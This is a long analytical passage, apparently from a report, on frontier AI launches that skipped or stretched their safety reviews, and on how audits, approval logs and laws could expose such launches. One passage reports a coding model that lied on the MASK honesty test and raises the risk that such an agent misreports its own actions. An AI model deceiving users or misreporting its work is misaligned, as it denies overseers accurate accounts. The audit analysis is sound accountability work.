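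Publishing a report on launch day does not prove compliance either. OpenAI released a system card alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, and the dispute arose from what critics read in it. This gives companies an incentive to disclose less. OpenAI got into trouble partly because it wrote down which safeguards it lacked, and a company that publishes nothing gives critics less evidence. Thezvi acknowledges this problem, noting that California's law punishes OpenAI for making good commitments and being honest about not having met them.

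The delays still mattered because a safety report is most useful in the first weeks after launch, when customers are deciding whether to rely on a model and outside researchers can point out tests that the developer forgot. People who used Gemini 2.5 Pro before 16 April did not have Google's card to consult.

### How a label can take a launch outside a rule

Google's rule on technical reports depends on whether it calls a model experimental, and it chooses the label itself. It has not always used its labels consistently. The April card described the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "Preview". After releasing an update in May, Google revised the card and explained in a footnote that the version "previously identified as 'Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview'" was now called "Experimental (03-25)" to distinguish the two versions clearly. That is a sensible reason, but a label that Google can change later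 is a poor basis for deciding what it was obliged to publish in March.

Some models never leave the experimental stage. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page notes that Gemini 2.0 Pro "was released as an experimental model only". If Google publishes a technical report only when a model moves past that stage, it could offer a model like this to the public from release to retirement without ever having to publish one. Labeling a model "experimental" warns users that it may be unreliable, but does not make it less capable or limit how many people can use it.

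A dispute over Google's Deep Think in February 2026 was about whether the company had released a new model or only a new way of running an old one. Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini spends longer on hard problems. An update released on 12 February scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the standard Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied.

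A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls it Google's most advanced model for complex tasks. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on this model, which would mean that users had an unannounced frontier model for seven days. The timing makes this plausible but does not prove it. Some of the improvement could have come from the extra thinking time, which the standard model's score does not include.

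A score that more than doubles is a material increase whichever model produced it, so Google's rule called for new evaluations. When pressed, the spokesperson added that Google had carried out additional safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. If so, Google probably followed its rule on testing, and its first answer was a weak and unnecessary defence. Google did not publish the results at the time.

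xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 is the clearest conflict between a written rule and a launch. In August 2025 xAI published a fuller version of its safety framework, which set a limit on dishonesty: it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. About a week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI's justification was that the model was built for coding, so the limit did not apply.

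This argument has some merit, because MASK measures whether a model will state things it does not believe under pressure, and people do not usually ask a coding tool for its beliefs. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on a user's computer, where it might, for instance, misreport what it has done. Her reply is persuasive, but the stronger objection is that xAI had just written the limit and could have included an exception for coding models. xAI did review the model, but released it even though the result failed the company's own standard.

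Developers have good commercial reasons to interpret their rules this way. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" under its earlier versions, because crossing a threshold could have forced the company to slow down while its competitors did not. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But Gallagher credits Anthropic with the strongest reputation for safety, and there is little reason to expect the pressure to be weaker at other developers.

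In February 2026, Anthropic responded to that pressure by dropping its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Critics can reasonably object to the new policy, but a company that openly amends a voluntary rule before a launch has not bypassed it. OpenAI could have amended its clause on misalignment safeguards in the same way. It would have faced a few days of bad publicity, but the Midas Project would have had no breach to allege.

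## Which records would have exposed each bypass?

Comparing two dated records would settle most of these disputes quickly, but outsiders have never had both. One shows what the company released and when, and the other shows what its reviewers had cleared by then.

The table below matches records to cases. Serving logs, which it refers to, are a company's automatic records of which model version answered each request. The table also covers two complaints about how managers treated a review. In 2023 The New York Times reported that two Google reviewers had advised against releasing the chatbot Bard, and that the head of their group then changed their evaluation. In 2024 employees told The Washington Post that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of GPT-4o, which it launched that May.

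| Case | Records to compare | Who held them | Known to exist? | What they could not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in Bing in India | Serving logs and weight-transfer records, against DSB approvals | Microsoft (logs); both companies (transfers, approvals) | DSB paperwork on GPT-4, yes; surviving logs, unknown | Who ordered the test and what they knew |
| ChatGPT | The launch decision, against board notices and minutes | OpenAI and its directors | Other emails to the board, yes; a notice about ChatGPT, no | What anyone told a director aloud; how safe the model was |
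| Three GPT-4 enhancements | Altman's statement, against the DSB's signed decision on each feature | OpenAI and Microsoft | Some documents, yes; separate signed decisions, unknown | Whether Altman lied or was mistaken |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Altman's message, against a written legal opinion; the launch date, against the DSB's decision | OpenAI (message, opinion); both companies (decision) | Screenshots, yes; a written opinion, no | Spoken legal advice; how safe the model was |
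| Bard | Successive versions of the risk evaluation | Google | Reportedly the evaluation; probably its edit history | Whether the changes made it more accurate |
| GPT-4o | Test completion times, against the date OpenAI committed to launch | OpenAI | Probably, but not public | Whether the tests were thorough enough |
| Grok's prompt | The log of prompt changes, against approvals | xAI | Almost certainly | Whether anyone asked the employee to make the edit |

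### The Indian test

OpenAI gave Microsoft access to GPT-4 in the summer of 2022. OpenAI's record of that transfer would show that a launch in India was possible, but only Microsoft's serving logs could show when it happened, because they would include the first request from an Indian user that GPT-4 answered. If that request came before the DSB's approval, Microsoft launched too early.

The DSB's half of the comparison is less certain. There should be a file on GPT-4, but the documents Microsoft described to the UK government are those submitted for a review. Microsoft did not mention a signed and dated decision. An auditor could find a thick file on GPT-4 and still not know which version the DSB approved, or on what day.

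It should have been fairly easy to trace how GPT-4 got into Bing. Only "a select few teams" at Microsoft could reach the code and weights of OpenAI's models, according to the Lokmat Times's summary of a 2023 Wall Street Journal report. A list of the people on those teams and a log of what they installed would narrow the search to a small group. These records would not show who gave the order, or whether that person knew the DSB had not acted.

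The logs may also be gone. Companies often delete records of users' conversations after a while to protect privacy, and Microsoft has not said whether it kept these logs. It corrected its denial in 2024, which suggests it still had the records or staff who remembered the test.

### ChatGPT and the board

OpenAI's executives discussed ChatGPT at a meeting a few weeks before its launch, so an auditor would read everything OpenAI sent its directors between that meeting and the launch on 30 November 2022. In his 1 October email about a smaller model, Altman promised more discussion at the next board meeting, so the minutes of that board meeting are the obvious place to look for any mention of ChatGPT. The directors would also have their own copies of any notice they received, so the auditor would not have to rely on OpenAI's files alone.

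If the minutes do not mention ChatGPT, that would be decent evidence that nobody raised it at the meeting, though someone could still have phoned one director about it. To judge how well OpenAI had tested the product, an auditor would instead need the pre-deployment risk analysis that OpenAI had described as part of its approach.

### GPT-4's extra features and GPT-4 Turbo

Helen Toner caught the false report about the three GPT-4 enhancements by asking for documents, so some record of the DSB's decisions existed and a director could get it. It is unclear whether the DSB signed a separate decision for each feature. A single entry such as "GPT-4 enhancements: approved" would have seemed to support Altman even if reviewers had cleared only one of the three.

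The directors also depended on the CEO for this information, though McCauley testified that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", The Mendocino Voice reported. If the DSB had sent its decisions straight to the board, the directors would not have needed to trust him on this point. They would still have needed the launch dates to know whether OpenAI released a feature before the DSB approved it.

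The missing document for GPT-4 Turbo is a written legal opinion, which would include its author's name, its date and the lawyer's assumptions about the model. Murati could have asked Altman for it instead of comparing his account with Kwon's. Nobody has produced one. Its absence would show that there was no exemption if OpenAI accepted only written exemptions, but it proves little if OpenAI also accepted spoken ones, since lawyers often give quick advice in conversation.

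OpenAI could probably withhold such a legal opinion from outsiders, because the law protects lawyers' confidential advice to clients. An auditor working for the company could at least confirm that an opinion existed and when the lawyer wrote it.

A dated record of the DSB's decision on GPT-4 Turbo would be more useful than any legal opinion, because it would show whether Murati or Musk's lawyer was right about the review and whether approval came before the launch.

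### Bard, GPT-4o and Grok

The dispute over Bard is about the content of a review, so the useful record is the evaluation's edit history. The head of the reviewers' group said she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added further risks. Comparing the reviewers' draft with the version that reached Google's executives would show whether the recommendation against launching had been removed. The history would also show who removed it, though not whose judgement of Bard was better. Google's document software saves earlier versions automatically, so a history probably exists unless someone copied the text into a new file.

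Exposing a bypass in GPT-4o's case would require comparing times. In a story carried by the Sun Journal, an OpenAI representative said he had realised in April that the testing schedule would be tight and had agreed a "fallback plan" with company leaders, including Murati. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for weeks before the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities.

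This is a good defence if it is accurate, because a company with a tested substitute can fix a launch date without deciding the result of the review. An auditor could check it using the plan as written in April and records of when each test finished, when the Safety Advisory Group received its summary of the risks, and which version users got on launch day. If the last test finished after OpenAI had started serving the new version, the fallback plan had not protected anyone. Completion times can't show whether a test was any good.

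The Grok bypass would have been the easiest to expose. xAI knew when the employee had edited the prompt and that the employee had evaded code review, so it almost certainly had a log of prompt changes. A program could compare that log with the list of approvals every minute and alert someone when a change had no approval. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, describes a related danger called configuration drift. After an audit, the developer changes the system's prompt, filters or tools, so the findings no longer describe what people are using.

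### Why sampling approval files never finds a missing one

An auditor checking whether a developer follows its release procedure cannot find a launch that had no approval by reading the approval files, even all of them, because such a launch has no approval file. Carefully reading ten files picked at random would show whether those forms were complete and the right people had signed.

Financial auditors have the same problem with sales that a company leaves out of its books. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of listed American companies, warns that an auditor can't detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. The auditor has to start from a source that includes them. For example, an auditor looking for unrecorded sales can sample shipping documents and check that each shipment appears in the accounts, because the goods left the warehouse whether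 or not anyone recorded the sale.

Auditors test the completeness of accounts by tracing each shipment to an entry in them. For AI models, the auditor traces each launch to an approval. The auditor lists every launch and checks the records for an earlier approval of that version for that use. Any launch without one is an exception.

Some recent proposals for auditing AI developers do not start from launches. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, a 2025 proposal for outside checks on whether developers follow their own rules, suggests breaking each promise into specific controls and testing a random selection of them. This is a sensible way to find out whether a procedure works when people use it, but a poor way to find a team that never used it. In an example from Brundage and colleagues, a more demanding audit might conclude that the developer followed the release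 procedure "for this deployment", but the auditors would already have to know about the deployment.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer made 40 launches in a year and has 38 approvals, each for a different launch. One approval is dated after its launch. The completeness test finds three exceptions: two launches with no approval and one with a late approval.

Suppose the auditor has time to check only ten of the 40 launches, chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the two unapproved launches is

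1 − C(38,10) / C(40,10) = 1 − (30 × 29) / (40 × 39) ≈ 0.44

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible samples that miss both launches. The auditor therefore has about a 44% chance of finding that something is wrong, and only about a 6% chance of finding both.

| What the auditor checks | Chance of finding an unapproved launch | Chance of finding the late approval |
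|---|---|---|
| 10 of the 38 approvals | 0% | 26% |
| All 38 approvals | 0% | 100% |
| 10 of the 40 launches | 44% | 25% |
| All 40 launches | 100% (finds both) | 100% |

The chances of finding the late approval apply only if the auditor compares each approval with the launch date. An auditor who reads only the approval would miss the problem because the document itself would look normal.

Increasing the sample size improves the odds of detection slowly. The auditor would have to check 27 of the 40 launches to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the unapproved pair, and at that point it would make more sense to check the other 13 too. The PCAOB standard justifies sampling by the time and cost of examining everything, but under it auditors should individually examine any items for which they can't accept the risk of missing an error. Forty launches is a small number, and one unreviewed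 frontier model could matter more than all the others together.

The auditor has to match each launch to its own approval, because comparing only the totals can undercount unapproved launches. If three of the 38 approvals were for models the developer never launched, five launches would have no approval instead of two.

An exception is also only a reason to ask questions. According to the same standard, a payment without evidence of approval may still have been properly authorised. Likewise, the DSB may have approved a launch and lost the paperwork, or the rules may have exempted a minor update. But the developer should have to produce the evidence, and an auditor who is told that a file is missing should consider what this implies about the people responsible for keeping it.

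### Launches missing from the list

Checking the approvals for all 40 listed launches won't expose a launch that is missing from the list. If a partner made a 41st launch and nobody added it, the auditor won't look for its approval and will report that the other 40 are in order.

Microsoft's test of the chatbot in India could easily have been a launch of this kind. OpenAI's list of its own releases would not have included it, and Semafor noted that Microsoft did not at first reveal it. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine a developer's best-known product and miss a riskier one elsewhere. Their examples include preview versions for partners and model weights that a developer has moved to a data centre controlled by a customer.

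Even Microsoft's own list might not have exposed the bypass, because Sydney had been running in India since 2020. When GPT-4 replaced the earlier model, a list of products would have shown an old trial and no new launch. The list has to include model versions as well as products. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors develop statistical signatures of models, which would let them check whether the model answering users is the one they examined. Such a check might have revealed that Sydney's model had changed.

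An auditor should therefore build the list from sources that the release team does not control. Serving logs are the best source, followed by records of weight transfers and customers' bills. Public evidence can fill some gaps. Deepa Gupta's complaint was on Microsoft's support forum more than two months before the new Bing launched. An auditor who searched the forum for reports of unfamiliar chatbots could have asked what Sydney was and which model it ran on.

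Brundage and colleagues also propose compute accounting, tracking how a developer uses its computing power and looking for activity the developer can't explain. This could expose a large secret training run but probably not a small trial, because answering a few thousand users takes very little computing power compared with everything else a company like Microsoft does.

What an audit can expose also depends on its depth, for which Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks and largely believe what the company tells them. At the second, they spend several months reading release checklists and decision records and interviewing staff, but can still miss systems that the company has not disclosed. Auditors can expect to find most concealment only at the third level, with access to everything over several years. Brundage and colleagues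 thought in January 2026 that this might become possible in early 2027 if investment began soon. An ordinary audit could have caught the late approval in the worked example, but not a launch that both partners had left out.

### What an approval record needs to contain

A completeness test also fails if the approvals are too vague to match to anything. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, by Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), finds that engineering tools record data, code and test scores in detail but often omit who approved a change, on what conditions and why. That information is either left in emails or never written down. Ojewale and colleagues propose keeping approvals and waivers in the same permanent record as the technical history.

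At a minimum, each approval should contain:

- **The model version.** The identifier should come from the weights themselves, with the system prompt and filters attached. "GPT-4" is too vague, because the version in India in 2022 was not the one OpenAI released in March 2023.
- **The permitted use and users.** This means the product, the company running it, the countries and the maximum number of people.
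- **The conditions.** These might include an end date or a filter that must stay on.
- **The decision-makers.** Each should appear by name and role. For a joint body such as the DSB, the record should show which company each person represented.
- **The time.** It should come from a clock that the people signing can't change.
- **Any dissent.** The record should give the objections and who made them, or state that there were none.

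For the Indian test, an approval record might have limited the test to one version of GPT-4 and up to 5,000 Bing users in India, ending on January 31, 2023, and required a named employee to read users' complaints every day. Microsoft would have known when it needed to ask for approval again, and that employee would have been responsible for noticing Gupta's post.

Exemptions need the same record. Otherwise, a launch that reviewers properly exempted looks the same in the files as one that nobody reviewed, and an executive can settle whether a launch was exempt by claiming that a lawyer said so.

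*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), which proposes a standard approval file, adds the version of the policy that reviewers applied and a list of the evidence they saw. The policy version would have been useful in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI said it had meant something narrower than its published rule. A pre-launch note explaining how reviewers read the clause would have been much more convincing than one that appeared with the release.

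Companies will most want to leave dissent out of these records. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests that a developer's own auditors should read unredacted board and committee minutes to see whether any launch went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns. They can find this only if someone wrote the concerns down. But *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* points out that evidence that a company knew of a danger and didn't respond properly could help prove negligence in court. The company's lawyers may therefore prefer a short record with no objections.

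That preference is understandable but probably mistaken in the long run, because a record that includes an objection and a good answer to it would help the company show that it had taken care. If Google had kept the Bard reviewers' recommendation in the file, along with their manager's reasons for disagreeing, the reviewers would have had much less to complain about.

### Cost

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an outside audit of a frontier developer would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level of assurance and $1 million or more at the second. The highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. Senior staff would also lose time to interviews, and lawyers would have to check which documents the auditors could see.

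These prices are for examining a company's safety work in depth, and matching launches to approvals is a small part of that. Once the reviewers have made their decision, recording the approval and who read the test results takes a few minutes. OpenAI's representative said that organising the human evaluators for GPT-4o cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so keeping such a record would add little to the cost of testing a model like that.

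Workload is a stronger objection for changes as small as Grok's prompt edit, because a developer may make thousands of them a year and a committee could not review each one. But software can do the matching at that scale, and a second engineer's approval is enough for most prompt changes.

### False entries and unrecorded conversations

Someone who launched a model before it was approved could backdate the approval. A tamper-evident log makes this difficult. The software calculates a short code, called a hash, from each entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If anyone later changes or inserts an entry, every hash from that point on changes.

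A company that controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every hash after it. To make such changes detectable, it can send the latest hash to its partner or auditor every day. If it later adds an approval to last month's entries, the recalculated hash won't match the one the outsider holds. *AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes letting outsiders repeat the calculation themselves, so that they do not have to trust the developer.

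Even with these records, an executive could falsely report, on the right day, that the tests had finished. To catch this, auditors would have to compare the approval with computer records of when each test ran. A false entry would at least include a name and a time, whereas no one has such a record of the decision to use GPT-4 in India.

An approval log can't show that it is complete, either. *Law at the Speed of AI*, a 2026 proposal for keeping records of what AI systems do, observes that an action nobody logs leaves no gap in the chain of records. A chain of 38 approvals would therefore look intact even if there had been 40 launches.

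People can also avoid the log by talking. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* warns that staff who expect outsiders to read their messages may move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no trace. Ilya Sutskever, for example, testified that he sent OpenAI's directors his memo about Altman by disappearing email because he was worried it would leak. His worry was understandable, and the memo survived and became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit, but investigators can't count on such messages surviving.

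A company can require that a spoken approval has no effect until somebody enters it in the log. Under this rule, Altman and Murati could have discussed GPT-4 Turbo however they liked, but the model would have needed a DSB approval or a written exemption before launch. A company should not try to record every conversation, because that would make people more guarded without making the models safer.

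### Secrecy between partners

Microsoft and OpenAI each had reasons to keep records from the other. Serving logs show how many customers a product has and where they live, and a list of planned approvals shows a company's release schedule. Microsoft also had to protect its users' conversations.

Comparing the companies' records requires sharing very little sensitive information. Microsoft could have told OpenAI only which version of GPT-4 had begun serving users in India, and when. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that companies use shared identifiers for models and events, so that each can keep its own records and an investigator can still connect them. If even a date is too sensitive, an independent auditor could see both companies' records and report only the mismatches. Companies planning a merger already do something similar by letting a separate team read confidential files that the people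 making commercial decisions never see.

Auditors create a security risk. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* cites an insider at Amazon Web Services who found a weakness during a security review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. This risk is a good reason to limit access to a model's weights, but a much weaker reason to hide a list of launches and approvals, which would not help anyone steal or misuse a model.

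### Blocking unapproved versions

The methods described so far detect a bypass after users have the model. A technical block could prevent some of these launches. Before loading a model for public use, a server would calculate an identifier from the weights and check for a signed approval covering that version, product and country. If there were none, the server would not start.

The block would also solve much of the completeness problem. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that a log is good evidence of completeness when every action has to pass through a checkpoint that records it first. If a model can reach users only through the checkpoint, every launch is recorded automatically, including a pilot in India that someone might otherwise forget to list.

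Such a block in Microsoft's systems would have stopped engineers from putting GPT-4 into Sydney without an approval naming Bing and India. Altman's message about the legal department would not have lifted the block for GPT-4 Turbo. For the GPT-4 enhancements, OpenAI would have needed a separate switch and approval for each feature, because the features could have run on weights that the DSB had already cleared.

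The block would have made less difference in the other cases. Bard and GPT-4o could both have passed it, because a server can check that somebody approved a model but not that the tests were thorough or the evaluation honest. ChatGPT would have passed too, unless OpenAI had required that the board be notified before release.

Bypasses are hardest to prevent when a partner holds the weights. OpenAI could block an unapproved launch on its own servers, but Microsoft could load its copy on a machine without the check. OpenAI could have encrypted the weights and kept the key until the DSB approved a launch, but that would also have stopped Microsoft from preparing and testing Bing, which it had a legitimate need to do. Once Microsoft's engineers had the key for testing, encryption alone would not have stopped them from using it to serve the public. Special hardware might allow testing but block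 public use, but Brundage and colleagues include hardware checks only in their highest level of assurance, which they consider infeasible today. Until that changes, a developer has to rely on its contract with the partner and on an auditor who can see the partner's servers.

Companies also need a way round the block in an emergency. If a live model starts giving users dangerous advice at night, engineers should be able to replace it without waiting for a committee. The safest replacement is a version that reviewers have already approved, which the block would allow anyway. For any other version, the system could require two people to authorise the change, notify the reviewers at once and switch the new version off after a day or two unless the reviewers approve it. Under these rules, the employee who changed Grok's prompt at 3:15 a.m. would have needed a colleague's agreement, and the system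 would have notified xAI's reviewers immediately.

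## How did the cases come out, and would today's laws expose them sooner?

OpenAI and Microsoft held the records that could have exposed the disputed launches, but neither published them. The public learned of these launches from a former employee, a former director and a reporter, in most cases about a year and a half later. Musk's lawsuit later produced sworn testimony, but the jury decided the case on a filing deadline. California and the European Union now regulate frontier models, and New York will from January 2027, but a repeat of the Indian test could still escape all three laws.

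### How long the public waited

| Case | What happened | First detailed public account | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in Bing in India | Test in the second half of 2022 | Former employee in The New York Times, 4 June 2024 | 17 to 22 months |
| ChatGPT | Launch on 30 November 2022 without notice to the board | Former director on a podcast, late May 2024 | 18 months |
| Three GPT-4 enhancements | Altman's statement to the board, winter of 2022 | Excerpt from Keach Hagey's book, late March 2025 | Over two years |
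| GPT-4 Turbo | Launch on 6 November 2023, after Altman's statement to Murati | The same excerpt | Almost 17 months |

The range for India is wide because Microsoft has not published the dates of the test. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so the test is very unlikely to have started before then. Counting from Deepa Gupta's complaint on 23 November gives 559 days.

Gupta's complaint was public from the day it was posted, but it exposed nothing because hardly anyone outside the two companies knew that Microsoft had GPT-4 or that the model needed the DSB's approval.

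A director's request for documents uncovered the truth fastest. Helen Toner made such a request and found that the report about the three enhancements was false. She did so by November 2023 at the latest, since the discovery contributed to Altman's firing. But the board did not make the discovery public. Directors generally have to keep company business confidential, and when the board dismissed Altman, it told the public only that he had not been "consistently candid", without giving an example.

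The former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, knew of the Indian test only second-hand, but his account was specific enough that Microsoft had to withdraw its denial. Books and magazines took longer but drew on more witnesses and on documents. Farrow and Marantz's investigation for The New Yorker used memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

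Court discovery, where each side must give the other evidence, was the slowest route but produced the best evidence. The jury saw Murati's deposition 30 months after OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo. Discovery also required a plaintiff as rich as Musk. His lawyers chose their questions to win a case about OpenAI's nonprofit status, which is probably one reason nobody established the date of the DSB's decision on Turbo.

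In their August 2024 letter, published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, Warren and Trahan gave Altman two weeks to provide a "detailed accounting" of every time an OpenAI product had bypassed safety protocols. They also asked who could veto a release and who could overrule the veto. A letter from two members of Congress has no legal force, and OpenAI has not published such an accounting.

### Why people inside OpenAI kept quiet

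Until May 2024, OpenAI routinely asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Many employees had most of their wealth in vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Warren and Trahan wrote that employees who broke the agreement would lose all of that equity.

The agreements became public in mid-May 2024, and on 23 May OpenAI sent a memo releasing former employees from them. Toner's podcast interview came out within a week and Kokotajlo's account within two. The agreements don't explain well why either story hadn't come out sooner, because Toner had been a director, not an employee, and Kokotajlo had refused to sign when he left that spring, putting his equity at risk. They better explain the silence of everyone else who had heard about "the breach" in India.

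They also can't explain why current employees, who had their jobs to think about, said nothing. Warren and Trahan observed that OpenAI's employees seemed to have raised safety concerns publicly only after a product was out. In July 2024 a group of whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements broke federal law. They alleged, among other things, that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.

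OpenAI also had no anonymous channel for worried employees in 2022. It introduced its hotline, the "Integrity Line", in March 2024, more than a year after the Indian test. Tasha McCauley heard about the test only by chance. A hotline report might have reached the whole board, if whoever received it had passed it on. Warren and Trahan asked how many hotline reports had reached the directors, but OpenAI has not published a figure.

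### The WilmerHale inquiry

The best opportunity to establish the facts from inside OpenAI came after Altman's firing and return. Ronan Farrow said in the interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that the directors who had fired Altman demanded an independent investigation as a condition of leaving the board. A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023, and the firm finished its investigation in March 2024.

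OpenAI says the inquiry was comprehensive. According to its announcement, the committee gave WilmerHale the resources and authority it needed, and the firm investigated problems it found itself as well as those the old board had raised. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" but had moved too fast, without conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman answer its concerns. OpenAI's new directors then expressed full confidence in him.

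The criticism of the old board has some merit, because Sutskever's evidence on GPT-4 Turbo was second-hand. WilmerHale could have interviewed Jason Kwon, the lawyer whose opinion was in dispute, and read whatever he had written. If it did, nobody outside has seen what it found.

WilmerHale may never have written a report for OpenAI to withhold. The New Yorker found that the firm gave only oral briefings, according to eDiscovery Today's *Sam Altman May Control* (2026). OpenAI's announcement mentions briefings, findings and a summary but no written report, so when OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) said the lawyers "submitted their report", this was probably loose wording.

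Farrow called this extraordinary and compared it with WilmerHale's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which produced hundreds of published pages. An ordinary reason to avoid a written report is that opponents in a lawsuit may try to obtain it, and Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. But the oral format meant that later directors had to rely on what people told them. Altman told the magazine he believed every director who joined after his return had received the briefings. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie", in a passage thezvi quotes. Some directors told the magazine that the doubts might call for another investigation.

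WilmerHale found that the directors fired Altman over lost trust, not product safety, while McCauley testified that his claims about DSB approval were a factor. Both can be true if WilmerHale classed a false statement about a safety review as a problem of trust rather than safety, which is a defensible way to describe why the directors fired him. The finding leaves open whether the DSB had approved the features, and the summary does not mention the DSB.

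### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury in Oakland unanimously rejected Musk's claims after less than two hours of deliberation. Musk had accused Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and Microsoft of helping them. The jury found that he had sued too late. It did not rule on the merits, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

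The law gave Musk three years to bring his main claim, and he sued in 2024. The jury found that he had known about OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, KTVU reported. She said so much evidence supported the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk said he would appeal, and an appeal on this ground would be about what he knew and when.

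So the verdict neither vindicates nor discredits OpenAI's account of its safety reviews. Even a verdict on the merits might not have resolved the dispute over the reviews, because Musk could have won or lost the argument about the charity regardless of what the DSB had done. Gonzalez Rogers had warned the lawyers early on that the case was "not a trial on the safety of AI", Piedmont Exedra reported. She also told the jurors that lawyers' questions and statements are not facts, which applies to the claim by Musk's lawyer that GPT-4 Turbo skipped its review.

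OpenAI's safety witness, Zico Kolter, chairs the board's safety committee. He testified that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety, but he joined the board in August 2024, after all the disputed launches. Altman came closest to addressing the directors' complaints when he testified, "I was not trying to deceive the Board", and called what had happened "misunderstandings".

### What Anthropic admitted about itself

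Anthropic published its own lapses without a lawsuit. In October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it had adopted in September 2023, and said it had not always followed the policy to the letter. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and the policy had been unclear about where staff should record changes to some provisional tests. In other tests, Anthropic had not used standard techniques that might have slightly improved the model's performance, so the results may have understated its abilities.

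Anthropic judged that none of this had created much risk. It said it had spent the extra three days improving the evaluations, and that the models were far enough from the danger thresholds for the weaker tests not to matter.

These are small admissions, and a three-day delay is easier to admit than an unapproved launch. Anthropic also chose what to look for and what to publish. But the admission about weak tests was substantial, because an outsider reading only the scores could not have known about it. Anthropic also disclosed the lapses within about a year, a shorter delay than in any of the OpenAI cases, even though it faced no whistleblower or court order.

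In the version of the policy published at the same time, Anthropic set up a way for staff to report breaches anonymously and promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage safety complaints. Anthropic had its own reason to make that promise, because in July 2024 one of its founders, Sam McCandlish, had acknowledged that some of its severance agreements contained non-disparagement terms.

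### What the three laws require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break them. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Microsoft have signed, sets out how a developer can comply.

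| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers a limited test through a partner? | Perhaps, unless the main purpose was to develop or evaluate the model | Perhaps, on similar terms | Only if the model is on the EU market |
| Report due by launch? | Yes, to the public | Yes, to the public | Yes, to the Commission's AI Office, with some grace periods |
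| Must developers keep approval records? | No | No | Not as such, but the Code requires safety documentation for ten years |
| Penalty for false statements? | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for misleading the Commission |
| Protects whistleblowers? | Employees who work on risk | Only through general labour law | Employees, former employees and contractors |
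| Can outsiders see internal records? | No general right | No general right | The Commission can demand documents and access to the model |

### The Indian test under California law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) would not have covered GPT-4. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of that. OpenAI's 2022 revenue was also far below the $500 million threshold for a "large frontier developer", which has more duties under the law. It is more useful to ask what would happen if OpenAI and Microsoft did the same thing today with a model above the compute threshold.

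The answer depends mostly on how the Act defines "deploy". A developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use or for "combination with other software". The definition sets no minimum number of users and does not require them to be in California. On a plain reading, OpenAI would have deployed its model on the day it gave Microsoft the weights to build into Bing, and would have owed the public a report before Microsoft served any users in India.

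But the definition excludes making a model available to a third party "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it. OpenAI could argue that Microsoft received the weights to test them. Microsoft could argue that the trial in India was also an evaluation, since it has described limited releases as part of its safety work. That argument is weak if the users thought they were using a search engine, but the Act does not specify whose purpose counts.

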